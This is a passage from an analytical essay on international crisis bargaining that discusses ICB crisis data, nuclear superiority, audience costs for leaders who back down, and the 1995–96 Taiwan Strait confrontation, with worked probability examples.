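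In their account, a crisis usually began with each side pressing the other. Once one side saw that the other was more determined, it looked for a way out, and the confrontation ended in war, capitulation or compromise. They had no separate category for stalemates, which is how the crises over Quemoy and Berlin ended.

They also traced how governments read each other's messages and found that misreadings were common. Officials usually fitted a new message to what they already believed about the rival. A minister who expected bluffs, for example, would take a new message as a bluff. Most changed their minds only when events contradicted them too plainly to explain away, and some never did. This finding comes from well-documented crises, because a historian has to establish what the sender meant before calling a message misread.

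### How the largest dataset defines a crisis

The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project began in 1975 and has become the main source for counting crises. Version 16 of its dataset covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021 and 1,131 crisis actors, meaning states whose leaders believed they were in a crisis.

Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, give three conditions for that belief. A state's top decision-makers must see a threat to basic values, know that they have limited time to respond, and think military hostilities are likely. Coders look for evidence of this in diaries, memoirs and speeches. They date the end of a crisis the same way, to the point when the last government felt the danger fall back towards normal.

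These conditions are broad enough to include very small disputes, such as those between Britain and Iceland over fishing in the 1970s and between Nicaragua and Honduras over a postage stamp in 1937. The dataset also includes one-sided crises, in which one state felt threatened but its adversary did not consider itself in a crisis. Hewitt and Wilkenfeld identified 109 of these between 1918 and 1994, roughly a quarter of the crises ICB had recorded for those years. They can hardly have been games of chicken, because one side did not know there was a contest. Hewitt and Wilkenfeld found that states behaved significantly differently in these one-sided crises.

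Coders record how each crisis ended separately for every state, according to whether that state achieved its basic goals.

| ICB outcome | Rule | Example | What it could mean in chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victory | The state achieved its basic goals | The United States, Britain and France in the Berlin blockade, 1948–49 | The rival swerved, or lost a war |
| Compromise | It achieved them in part | Egypt, Israel and the Soviet Union in the War of Attrition, 1969–70 | Both swerved, perhaps after fighting |
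| Stalemate | The crisis had no effect on them | Egypt and Saudi Arabia in the first Yemen crisis, 1962–63 | The confrontation faded |
| Defeat | It did not achieve them | Pakistan in the Bangladesh crisis, 1971 | The state swerved, or lost a war |

The last column is approximate because ICB measures violence on a separate four-step scale: no violence, minor clashes, serious clashes and full-scale war. Pakistan's defeat in 1971 came in a full-scale war with India, so it counts as a crash in chicken, but a state that quietly gave up its demand would get the same outcome code. To work out how often one side swerved, a researcher therefore has to combine the two scales rather than use the share of victories and defeats alone.

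Coding a whole crisis loses more detail. Brecher and Wilkenfeld call an outcome "definitive" only if every state involved saw it as a victory or defeat. If even one state saw a compromise or a stalemate, the outcome is "ambiguous". If Kennedy had seen the Cuban crisis as a victory and Khrushchev had seen it as a compromise, it would be coded as ambiguous, along with crises that petered out.

Governments can also be wrong about how the other side sees the result. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the Ussuri River in 1969, each government was dissatisfied with the outcome and believed the other was satisfied.

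### How often crises turn violent

*Back to the Brink*, a report from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, found that 45 percent of more than 450 international crises since the First World War involved no violence. The other 55 percent ranged from a few shots at a border to wars between great powers. Violence of some kind is therefore slightly more common than not once leaders think hostilities are likely, but the 55 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often rivals crash.

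The figure also depends on which measure of violence a researcher picks. ICB has one variable for any violence during a crisis and others for violence that a government used as a main method of handling the crisis. A border skirmish that no leader ordered can count as violence under the first variable but not under the others.

Counting only full-scale wars creates a different problem, because some crises began during a war that had already started. ICB treats a turning point in a war, such as Germany's defeat at Stalingrad, as a separate crisis. Of 55 war crises between 1946 and 2002, 17 began after the war did and 38 began before it. Only in those 38 did rivals enter a crisis and then crash, so counting all 55 would overstate the number of crashes by nearly half.

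The number of crises between nuclear rivals also depends on how those rivals are defined. ICB distinguishes states that have nuclear weapons from states that could absorb a first strike and still retaliate. China had nuclear weapons in 1969 but could not have retaliated after a first strike, so the Ussuri fighting counts as a crisis between nuclear-armed states but not as one under mutual deterrence. There are so few crises between nuclear powers that reclassifying one can noticeably change a percentage.

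The coding of individual crises can also change. When Brecher and Wilkenfeld released the 2003 version, they warned that new information and corrected errors would sometimes change single cases substantially, though they did not expect the overall trends to change. Such revisions matter much more to a count of 20 crises than to a count of all 512.

### Compellent threats and nuclear superiority

ICB selects cases by what leaders feared, while the political scientist Todd Sechser selected them by what leaders demanded. His dataset of compellent threats contains a little over 200 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state explicitly told another to change something and threatened force if it refused. The main question is whether the target complied.

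The two approaches can classify the same event differently. Kennedy's demand over Cuba succeeded, because Khrushchev removed the missiles, but Khrushchev also did fairly well when judged by his basic goals. Khrushchev's ultimatums over Berlin failed, but he stopped the flight of East Germans.

Other collections use different criteria for which confrontations to include. *Militarized Disputes, Crises, and Wars*, Hensel's guide to conflict data, lists a Correlates of War dataset of military disputes that goes back to 1816 and records whether the target responded in kind. It also lists Russell Leng's collection of more than forty crises between 1838 and 1980, which Leng chose as a representative sample. A dataset with many minor incidents will tend to show more confrontations that fizzled out than one limited to major crises, even if governments behaved the same way in both.

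In 2013, partly because of these choices, two articles in the same issue of the journal *International Organization* reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether nuclear weapons help a state win.

Matthew Kroenig studied about twenty ICB crises in which nuclear-armed states faced each other. The side with the larger arsenal achieved its basic goals a little over half the time, and the side with the smaller one did so about one time in seven. He attributed the difference to brinkmanship, arguing that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war is willing to run a higher risk of one, so its rival should give way first.

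The earlier example of a government under pressure gives some idea of how large this advantage could be. A side that would lose 100 in a crash should swerve once the risk passes about 2 percent. If the stronger side would lose only 50, it should swerve at about 4 percent. It would still have to judge the risk to within a couple of percentage points, and nobody came close to that precision in 1962.

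Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann compared compellent threats made by states with and without nuclear weapons. Nuclear states got their way with about a fifth of their threats, while states without nuclear weapons succeeded with about a third. A larger arsenal did not help either. They argued that nuclear weapons help a state defend what it has but are poorly suited to taking something new, because few people would believe a threat to use them over a limited demand.

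Both sets of figures could be right, because they measure different things. Kroenig compared nuclear-armed states facing each other in the same crisis, where a state could win by protecting what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann mostly compared nuclear states with non-nuclear ones, and counted a win only if a state made another state do something. If nuclear superiority mainly helps defenders, its effect would appear in Kroenig's data but not in theirs.

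Neither comparison isolates the effect of the weapons. In many of Kroenig's crises the side with more warheads was the United States, which usually had other advantages too, such as a stronger navy or economy. Kroenig also counted each pair of rivals twice, once from each side, but the second observation added little because when one side won, the other generally did not. Sechser and Fuhrmann's success rate may be too low, because a nuclear state may often get what it wants without issuing an explicit threat. Their list would then contain mainly targets who were already determined to resist.

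Selection may also hide part of any advantage in Kroenig's data. If Fearon is right, states that enter a crisis against a rival with more weapons should be unusually determined and therefore hard to push back. The evidence that nuclear superiority causes success is weak, and the two articles make a good case that it does not guarantee success, since the superior side in Kroenig's count fell short nearly half the time.

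### When restraint met restraint

Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) used ICB data on 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 to study the opening moves of a crisis instead of its ending. They wrote their report, *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, for a project supporting US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces.

The researchers divided each opening into three moves. One state, the challenger, does something that triggers a crisis for another, the defender. The defender responds, and the challenger makes a counter-response. Each move is either violent or non-violent, and an attack on a rival's proxy counts as violent. The same government can appear as the challenger in one observation and the defender in another. The researchers asked what made a non-violent reply more likely. Their statistical model estimated the response and the counter-response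 together and allowed for each side's military spending and level of democracy.

They tested 18 hypotheses, nine about the defender's response and nine about the challenger's counter-response.

| When a non-violent reply should be more likely | Defender's response | Challenger's counter-response |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary was restrained and spends heavily on its military | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
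| The adversary was restrained and has many alliances | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| The adversary was restrained and has high stakes | Opposite | Opposite |
| The adversary was restrained and its allies are strong and stable | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| The adversary used violence but is a democracy | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| The adversary used violence but has a stable regime | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
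| The adversary was restrained and the replying state respects human rights | Not confirmed | Confirmed |
| The adversary was restrained and women have political power in the replying state | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| The adversary was restrained and the replying state has an ally with many alliances | Confirmed | Confirmed |

Of the 18 predictions, five succeeded, eleven failed and two had results opposite to those predicted. If the researchers used the usual 5 percent threshold, about one test should have succeeded by chance, so the five successes are probably not all accidents. Beardsley and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the demands of the method, which requires dividing 300 crises among eight possible sequences of moves and then comparing different kinds of states within each.

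Defenders were more likely to answer a non-violent challenge without violence when the challenger was visibly strong. The researchers argue that this is because nobody mistakes a strong state's restraint for weakness. In October 2002, for example, an American official accused North Korea of acquiring technology to make nuclear weapons, and North Korea admitted it the next day. North Korea would already have known how powerful the United States was.

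A simpler explanation for some of these cases is that a weak state may avoid shooting at a superpower because it expects to lose. In five of the six further crises listed as fitting the pattern, the United States was directly or indirectly challenging Libya, Iraq or North Korea. A weak state's caution reveals little about how a state of similar strength would respond to American restraint, although the model does account for both sides' military spending.

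The pattern also had prominent exceptions. In 2008 Georgia answered a Russian troop movement in South Ossetia by mobilising and declaring war, though Russia was obviously stronger. In 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian fighter that had briefly entered its airspace.

States were also more restrained when violence would have lost them support. A challenger with a good human rights record was more likely to answer restraint with restraint, possibly because its public expected it to use force only after serious provocation. Both challengers and defenders also behaved more cautiously toward a restrained adversary when they were allied with a great power that had many alliances. Such a power has reasons to stop each ally from dragging it into a war.

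A crisis could begin with a peaceful exchange and still end in war. In September 2002 President George W. Bush made a non-violent challenge to Iraq by setting conditions for it to disarm. Iraq, the defender, responded without violence, as predicted, and let inspectors in, but the United States invaded in March 2003.

The two results that were the opposite of what the researchers predicted both concern stakes. They expected that when a state facing a grave threat showed restraint, its adversary would calm down, but the adversary was less likely to respond peacefully. States also met violence with violence more often when the stakes were low. In 36 of the 300 crises, or 12 percent, the actors saw little threat and still used violence in all three moves. Several were border clashes, such as the exchange of fire between India and Pakistan in 2014, which nobody expected to reach the capitals.

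The low-stakes result is roughly what chicken predicts, since rivals should hold firm more often when a crash would be mild. The researchers conclude that suddenly using force to frighten the other side into backing down is unlikely to work when little is at stake. They rightly call the finding speculative, because they proposed the explanation after seeing the results. ICB's measure of stakes is also awkward for testing the prediction, because it records whether a state feared grave damage or the end of its existence. That fear makes war more frightening, but it can also make yielding look worse.

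### What a record without nuclear war can prove

None of the crises in these datasets ended in a nuclear exchange between two states. We can use simple arithmetic to work out how encouraging that should be.

Suppose every crisis carries the same chance r of a nuclear exchange, and the result of one crisis has no influence on the next. The probability that n crises all pass without an exchange is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5 percent. With any higher r, a clean record would have been less than 5 percent likely. Taking logarithms gives

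n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Crises without a nuclear exchange | Bound from 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 512 | 0.59% | 0.58% |

The 512 ICB crises include many that took place before nuclear weapons existed and some, such as the dispute over Icelandic cod, in which nobody was going to use them. Kroenig's count of about twenty crises between nuclear-armed states is a more sensible sample, and it gives an upper bound of about 14 percent on the chance that a crisis leads to a nuclear exchange. If the true rate were that high, the chance of at least one exchange in another ten crises would be 78 percent, but a far lower rate would also fit the record.

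Even the 14 percent bound is too low, because the twenty crises were not independent. The same few rivals fought several of them, often over the same territory and under the same leaders. If the crises came from four rivalries of five crises each, and every crisis within a rivalry had to end the same way, there would be only four independent observations and the exact bound would be 53 percent. The outcomes of real crises are less closely related than that, so the right number of independent observations is between four and twenty. Beardsley and colleagues adjusted their margins of error for observations from the same crisis, but not for repeated crises between the same rivals.

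The crises also differed in how dangerous they were. If only ten of the twenty could have led to a nuclear exchange, the other ten provide no evidence about the risk, and the bound for the dangerous ones is about 26 percent. That bound is more relevant than the average to a government entering a crisis like the one over Cuba.

Selection is harder to correct for, because leaders presumably avoided some confrontations that looked too likely to end in nuclear war. A bound calculated from the crises that happened does not cover those risks. Suppose nuclear rivals entered twenty crises with a 1 percent risk each and stayed out of another twenty with a 20 percent risk each. The peaceful record would look the same if the avoided risks had been 2 percent or 50 percent.

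Researchers have begun to collect some of the missing cases. ICB now offers a dataset of "near crises", confrontations that did not fully meet its definition of a crisis, and *A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (Wilkenfeld, Beardsley and James 2026) includes a chapter on near crises and nuclear weapons. These data can show what kept some disputes from growing. But they cover only disputes that somebody noticed, so they leave out challenges that a government considered in private and dropped.

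## Backing down in public: evidence on face and audiences since 1994

When a leader makes a threat in public and then backs down, voters, opposition politicians and generals can see the retreat and may punish the leader for it. Political scientists call that penalty an audience cost. A government that drops a challenge in private avoids it. Bert Brown's subjects, bargaining in a laboratory, gave up money to retaliate after an audience told them they had looked weak. Since 1994 researchers have argued over whether presidents and prime ministers face similar pressure, and whether they can use it against a rival.

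### How a threat can tie a leader's hands

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis as a war of attrition in which a leader can attack, back down or escalate at each moment. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

Leaders who expect to retreat should therefore do so early or never make the threat, so a rival can learn from seeing who stays in. Suppose half of all governments would fight for a certain demand, and the other half would bluff if there were no penalty for backing down. Without that penalty, every government makes the threat, and the chance that one making it would fight stays at 50 percent. If audience costs deter four in five of the bluffers, that chance rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 percent.

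A threat can also change what a leader is willing to do. In the earlier example of brinkmanship, where swerving cost 1 and a crash cost 10, a side should hold out until the risk of a crash reaches 18 percent. If public anger adds *a* to the cost of swerving, that limit rises to (2 + *a*)/11. It is 55 percent when *a* = 4, and when *a* = 9 swerving is as bad as a crash. If *a* is any higher, the leader prefers a crash to swerving, so the game is no longer chicken.

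If only one side gets that far and its rival notices in time, the rival gives way. If both get that far before either has learned enough about the other, they fight, possibly over something neither would have fought for at the start.

In Fearon's model, military strength and interests that everyone can observe have no direct effect once a crisis has begun, because both governments took them into account when they decided to enter it. After that, the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is less likely to back down. This suggests that an elected leader could win a crisis by making threats so public that they can't be withdrawn, much like a driver in chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

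### Testing the penalty on voters

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used surveys to look for the penalty for backing down. He presented more than a thousand American adults with an invented crisis in which one country invades another. Some read that the president promised to stay out and did so, while others read that the president threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. In both versions, the invader won and American troops stayed home.

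Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. The penalty appeared under a wide range of conditions and was larger if the president had escalated further before retreating. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, they tended to mention inconsistency, damaged credibility and incompetence, as the theory predicts.

More recently, Lotem Bassan-Nygate and colleagues repeated this experiment and three others from international relations in seven democracies, including Brazil, India, Japan and Nigeria. The original American findings held up well abroad, so the basic result is fairly secure for people in democracies who read about an empty threat in a survey. But such surveys cannot measure how many people would notice an empty threat in the news.

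Leaders also have to consider the penalty for going to war, and Tomz did not compare it with the penalty for retreating. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out this gap and ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every possible outcome, including war. The comparison is crucial for Fearon's argument because a president who would lose 16 points by retreating should still retreat if he would lose 25 by fighting an unpopular war, and a rival who follows American politics might expect that.

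Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger raised another difficulty in 2016. One of Tomz's two presidents made a threat and broke it, while the other did neither. The course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)* call the treatment's effect "double-barreled". Kertzer and Brutger separated the two effects by adding a president who makes the threat and carries it out.

Suppose 60 percent of people approve of a president who stays out, 52 percent of one who threatens and fights, and 44 percent of one who threatens and retreats. The usual experiment compares the first president with the third, so it would measure an audience cost of 16 points. Half of that is a penalty for belligerence, since people already think less of a president who carries out the threat, and only the other 8 points are a penalty for inconsistency.

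Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the penalties for threatening and for retreating both depend on the leader's supporters. A leader who relies on doves may lose support mainly for threatening, while one who relies on hawks may lose it mainly for retreating.

Only the penalty for inconsistency makes retreating worse for a leader than following through. A leader incurs the penalty for belligerence whether or not they carry out the threat, so it can't commit them to acting. It could still make a threat more convincing, because a leader whose voters dislike threats loses support by making one.

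### The search for audience costs in real crises

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states, choosing the cases that looked most favourable to Fearon's theory. They found no clear case of a public that opposed using force before its leader made a threat and then punished the leader for not carrying it out, which would have been the best evidence for the theory.

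The Suez crisis came closest to a direct test. Israel had invaded Egypt by secret arrangement with Britain and France. On 30 October 1956, Britain and France told the Israeli and Egyptian armies to withdraw from the Suez Canal within 12 hours and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed its airfields and landed a small force, but stopped on 6 November after the United States threatened to cut Britain off from dollars it badly needed.

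In September, 49 percent of British respondents opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34 percent supported it. A few days after the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the crisis. Eden resigned in January because of his health, and his party won a larger majority at the next election. The opposition had attacked him fiercely for making the threat rather than for abandoning it, which fits Kertzer and Brutger's penalty for belligerence better than Fearon's theory.

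The Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, paid attention to British opinion. According to one of his advisers, film of a huge antiwar rally in London led him to cancel plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. So Eden's threat was less credible because he was answerable to the public, the opposite of what Fearon's theory would predict.

After Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in November 1979, voters punished President Carter mostly for seeming weak and incompetent, not for making an empty threat. In December, 76 percent approved of his handling of the crisis. By March 1980, 60 percent wanted stronger action, and in early April 77 percent thought he should have issued an ultimatum within the first 72 hours. The public had thus become hawkish before 17 April, when he first publicly threatened military action to free the hostages. A rescue attempt failed a week later,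 and he lost the election that November.

India's border dispute with China before their 1962 war looks more like a case of a leader trapped by his own words. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru published his uncompromising letters to Beijing in 1959, and Indian opinion turned strongly against China. He allegedly told a colleague that he would lose his office if he accepted a territorial swap. Richard Ned Lebow, who wrote an influential account of the crisis, thought the nationalism Nehru had stirred up left him unable to back down. Snyder and Borghard reply that Nehru and the public both wanted a hard line and wrongly expected India to win. Nehru also chose to send troops forward at the end of 1960, when public interest in the dispute had faded.

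During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy worried about looking weak. On 4 September 1962 he had warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviets put offensive missiles in Cuba, and in October he half-joked to his advisers that he should have said he didn't care. The day after he announced the quarantine, he and his brother agreed that he would have been impeached if he had done nothing. But he had issued the September warning largely because hawks at home were already pressing him. He had also left himself room by not specifying how he would respond, so McNamara could still ask, "We said we'd act. Well, how will we act?"

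None of this seems to have impressed Khrushchev. He apparently expected Kennedy to keep quiet about the missiles until after the November elections. Gromyko told him that the deployment would cause a political explosion in the United States, but he went ahead anyway.

Snyder and Borghard make a strong case that leaders rarely win by deliberately making it hard for themselves to back down. They are less convincing on whether public opinion can stop a leader from backing down, because they define audience costs narrowly, as the penalty for not carrying out a threat. This excludes the anger of people who wanted a hard line from the start. A prime minister who fears losing office has the same reason to hold firm whether voters would be angry about the broken threat or the softer policy.

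### Trachtenberg and his critics

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012. He studied about a dozen great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war, looking for evidence that the adversary understood that the democratic leader would find it hard to back down for fear of punishment at home. He found little evidence of this, and argued that democratic leaders usually avoid commitments that would be hard to abandon, that opponents ignore the ones they make, and that other factors explain the outcomes better.

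The political scientist Branislav Slantchev replied that Trachtenberg was partly criticising a claim that is not in the theory, which does not specify which kinds of government can generate audience costs. This is true of the central mechanism, which works for any leader who would suffer for retreating. But Fearon did argue that democracies should be able to signal their intentions better than authoritarian states, so it was fair for Trachtenberg to criticise that claim. Autocrats can have dangerous audiences too. Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's elected prime minister, lost power to his own army chief a few months after he retreated from Kargil in 1999.

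A better reply is that leaders who carefully avoid firm public commitments presumably expect to be punished for breaking them. The highest audience costs should then be the hardest to observe, because leaders who face them make only threats they mean to keep. Snyder and Borghard accept that this selection effect exists but say it is not enough to defend the whole theory. A threat that carries no risk of punishment cannot convince an opponent, and some leaders do get caught bluffing.

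Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco tried to get around the problem in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) by using a statistical model of disputes to estimate each country's audience costs. A free press, rules for appointing and removing leaders, and historical rivalries were all important. Higher audience costs encouraged a state to start disputes but discouraged others from challenging it. The second effect was larger, so the model predicts more peace overall if audience costs rise everywhere. The result depends on the model being right, because nobody can directly observe how a leader would have been punished for a retreat that never happened.

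### Making a retreat look reasonable

Snyder and Diesing found no twentieth-century crisis in which a leader used a threat to create a new commitment. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", which let them decide later what they had meant. They could then say that the rival's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that a small measure had carried out the threat. A cooperative rival or a third party could also help them back down. Eden, for example, could present his retreat as deference to Eisenhower.

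Leaders can also justify backing down by citing new information. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz ran survey experiments in which an American president made a threat and did not follow through. The penalty shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information that made backing down sensible, according to Snyder and Borghard. The Reagan administration dropped a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviets were not sending the country MiG fighters. But most voters cannot check what a president has learned, so a leader who simply wants to retreat can use the same excuse.

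Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* describes how Chinese officials often tell foreign governments that popular nationalism leaves Beijing little room to compromise. The claim is useful in bargaining whether or not it is true. The Communist Party can do much to control public opinion, so foreign governments have to guess how much of the nationalist anger it could calm.

Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested ways of calming it. In a survey experiment in China in 2015, they described a hypothetical conflict with Japan and gave people different justifications for not using force. The results suggest that leaders could reduce opposition to a retreat by:

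- threatening economic sanctions against Japan instead
- describing China as a peaceful nation
- stressing what a war would cost the economy
- accepting mediation by the United Nations.

A leader can combine several of these, and none requires Japan to concede anything. Quek and Johnston also point to evidence that Chinese leaders may prefer more flexibility in a crisis, which is the opposite of trying to lock themselves in.

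In 2019, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe reported two survey experiments in China, one about a hypothetical crisis and one that reminded people of real events. People disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force, much as Americans did in Tomz's survey. But they approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed. They also accepted restraint more readily if the government said that China would succeed later.

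The dissertation *Harnessing the Masses* adds that Chinese citizens weigh the losses from a conflict for themselves, so their support for hawkish policies can fade and give leaders a reason to back down. Beijing's behaviour seems consistent with this. *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* (Tønnesson 2023) examines three decades of disputes in the South China Sea and elsewhere. It argues that China tends to back down amid heavy rhetoric when it risks a major war, and to push forward when it expects little resistance.

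These findings are all reasons to treat loud Chinese rhetoric as weaker evidence of resolve than a specific threat of force. The rhetoric is still not safe to ignore, because the surveys asked ordinary people about imaginary crises or past events. China's leaders might worry more about rivals in the Party, or protesters already in the street, than about the average respondent.

### When threats make the other side firmer

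Quek and Johnston found that American military threats could make the Chinese public more hostile, which may make it harder for China to back down. An American president who threatens Beijing to protect Japan may therefore take away the political cover a Chinese leader needs to retreat.

Beijing has the same problem when it uses its own public to look determined. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 international affairs experts in countries including Japan, South Korea, India and Australia. They assessed a hypothetical crisis between China and their own country, then reassessed it after Beijing had issued a public threat and allowed online outrage and street protests to grow.

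The signal convinced the experts that China was more likely to use force, impose economic punishment and refuse to back down. But it did not make them want to give way. It affected their policy preferences mainly by provoking them, and those preferences generally shifted against Beijing's interests.

The earlier formula shows how both reactions can make sense. Suppose a government estimates the risk of a crash at 15 percent. With no audience cost, it should hold out, because its limit is 18 percent. If a public threat from its rival raises the risk to 25 percent, the government should swerve. But if the threat also adds 1 to the humiliation of yielding, the limit rises to 3/11, or 27 percent, so the government should still hold out, and the threat has made a crash more likely without gaining anything.

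Chubb's respondents were experts and former officials, who are closer to real decisions than the general public, but they did not have to take responsibility for a war. Their reactions are better evidence of the advice a government might get than of what it would do.

Concern for face is most likely to stop a leader from backing down when the public was already angry before the leader made a threat, and when retreating would look like obeying a foreign threat. Even then, the leader may be able to back down if the original threat was vague or if part of the bargain can be kept secret, as the Jupiter trade was. A rival that wants the leader to back down should make its own threats privately and not boast afterwards that they worked.

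## The Taiwan Strait in 1995–1996 and Kargil in 1999

In June 1995 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visited the United States for a reunion at Cornell University. Within ten months China was firing missiles into the sea near Taiwan's main ports, and the United States had ordered two aircraft carrier groups to the area. In 1999 Pakistani troops secretly crossed into Indian-held territory in Kashmir, and India and Pakistan fought for more than two months. Both had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which makes the Kargil conflict a rare case of sustained fighting between nuclear-armed states.

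### A visa and a silence

American presidents had kept Taiwan's leaders out of the country for more than 25 years. In April 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, that a visa for Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, would be inconsistent with America's unofficial relationship with Taiwan. In May the Senate voted 97 to 1 in favour of a visa, the House of Representatives supported it unanimously, and President Clinton gave way and approved it.

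In *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation*, Ross (2000) uses interviews with American officials and Chinese government advisers to reconstruct what followed. Beijing saw the visa as part of a trend, because the United States had sold Taiwan 150 fighter aircraft in 1992 and upgraded its dealings with Taiwanese officials in 1994. Beijing wanted Washington to rule out more visits and sign a new joint communiqué opposing Taiwan's independence. In July, China fired six missiles into the sea about 100 miles from Taiwan. Clinton answered with a confidential letter that repeated what presidents had privately told Beijing since 1972.

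China held more exercises in August and again in November, when its forces rehearsed a landing and attacked a mock-up of Taiwan's largest airport. American officials deliberately said very little in public. They knew the White House had broken its word and thought Beijing needed to vent its anger. They also wanted Taiwan to learn that provoking China had consequences.

Washington had stayed quiet to avoid escalation, but Chinese leaders took its silence as indifference. They concluded that the United States had not understood how much Taiwan mattered to them, and that the next exercises should therefore be more provocative. Scobell (1999), in *Show of Force*, adds that the mild response in 1995 led them to expect only a token reaction the next time.

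On 19 December 1995 the *Nimitz* became the first American carrier to sail through the Taiwan Strait since 1979. The ship was avoiding bad weather, though its passage looked like the clearest American signal of the year. American officials believed that Beijing hadn't noticed. Taiwan's government told the press about the passage in January, when it wanted to show that it had American support.

### Missiles and carriers

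Taiwan was due to hold its first direct presidential election on 23 March 1996. China massed more than 100,000 troops across the Strait and announced new missile tests, with one target zone barely 20 miles from the port of Keelung. On 8 March, local time, it fired three missiles.

China had told the United States that it would not attack Taiwan. A senior diplomat, Liu Huaqiu, was in Washington when the missiles landed, and Scobell thinks Beijing sent him to make sure the Clinton administration understood the limits of the exercise. American officials believed the assurance. Secretary of Defense William Perry had already said that an attack would be "a dumb thing" to do, since China could not invade Taiwan.

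Perry nevertheless told Liu over dinner that the tests were reckless, and then proposed sending a carrier group through the Strait. Officials were worried about America's reputation. They thought that if they did nothing, Beijing might go further next time and Asian allies might stop relying on the United States. Perry's colleagues wanted something less provocative, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs wanted the ships farther from China's coastal weapons. On 10 March they agreed to send two carrier groups and keep them out of the Strait. The *Independence* went to the waters east of Taiwan. The *Nimitz* came from the Persian Gulf, under orders to sail slowly, and never got close to Taiwan. Ross reports that Chinese leaders knew it was sailing slowly.

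Both governments therefore limited the danger while trying to look determined. This was much weaker brinkmanship than the escorted convoys of 1958. But a missile could still have gone astray, and not everyone in Beijing believed that the Americans would fight. In January a Chinese general had told a former American official that the United States would not threaten China with nuclear weapons again, because Americans "care a lot more about Los Angeles than Taipei."

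### Did Beijing swerve?

China had not planned an invasion, so the carriers did not prevent one. They did not stop the exercises either. China fired a fourth missile on 13 March, three days after the decision to send the carriers. On 15 March it announced another exercise, close to islands that Taiwan held, that ran until 25 March.

The best evidence for a partial retreat is in one of Ross's footnotes. China had also closed off an area of sea east of Taiwan, which its missiles could reach only by flying over the island, but it apparently cancelled two tests planned there. Ross thinks Beijing either decided it had already made its point or became more cautious after the carriers were sent. Scobell cites reports that soldiers wanted to fire between 2 and 18 more missiles. He also notes that China fired fewer missiles in March than in July, although the March operation was larger in almost every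 other way.

The American deployment may well have contributed to the cancellation of the tests. According to Scobell, Beijing had expected one carrier group and seemed surprised by two, and the *Independence* was on the same side of Taiwan as the unused target area. But the report of the cancellation comes from an American official, and nobody has published the Chinese order that would explain it. Beijing probably finished most of what it had planned and may have dropped the most dangerous part.

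### Why both governments could claim success

Ross argues that China and the United States both succeeded because they wanted different things. China wanted to change American policy. After the crisis, Washington gave Taiwan's leaders only transit visas and restricted what they could do in the United States. In 1997 American officials said publicly for the first time that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence, and Clinton said so himself in Shanghai in 1998. Earlier presidents had stated this policy only in private. Beijing wanted the assurance made public, whereas Kennedy could make a concession over Cuba because it was secret.

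The United States wanted China and its own allies to believe that it would defend Taiwan. Ross found that Chinese policymakers now assumed the United States would almost certainly defend Taiwan, even if Taiwan provoked the war by declaring independence. A few had begun to question whether China should respond to such a declaration with force.

China's success is harder to establish than America's. The public assurances came more than a year after the missiles, as part of a wider bargain in which Beijing made concessions on arms proliferation and human rights. Ross's Chinese sources are unnamed government advisers, who had reason to describe China's policy as effective. The missiles also brought China little lasting benefit in Taiwan. A party critical of Lee's policy towards the mainland did well in the legislative election of December 1995, but Lee won more than half the vote in March 1996.

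In work published in January 1999, Scobell judged the operation "largely successful" because Taiwan had moderated its words and deeds. That July, Lee described Taiwan's relationship with the mainland as a "special state-to-state" one, and in 2000 voters elected a president from the party that had traditionally favoured independence.

The crisis also changed what both militaries prepared for. The Pentagon made planning for a war with China a priority. China's armed forces began to assume that a war with Taiwan would also mean fighting the United States. In 1996, after the crisis, China opened talks to buy Russian destroyers whose missiles could threaten American ships, and it later placed more missiles opposite Taiwan.

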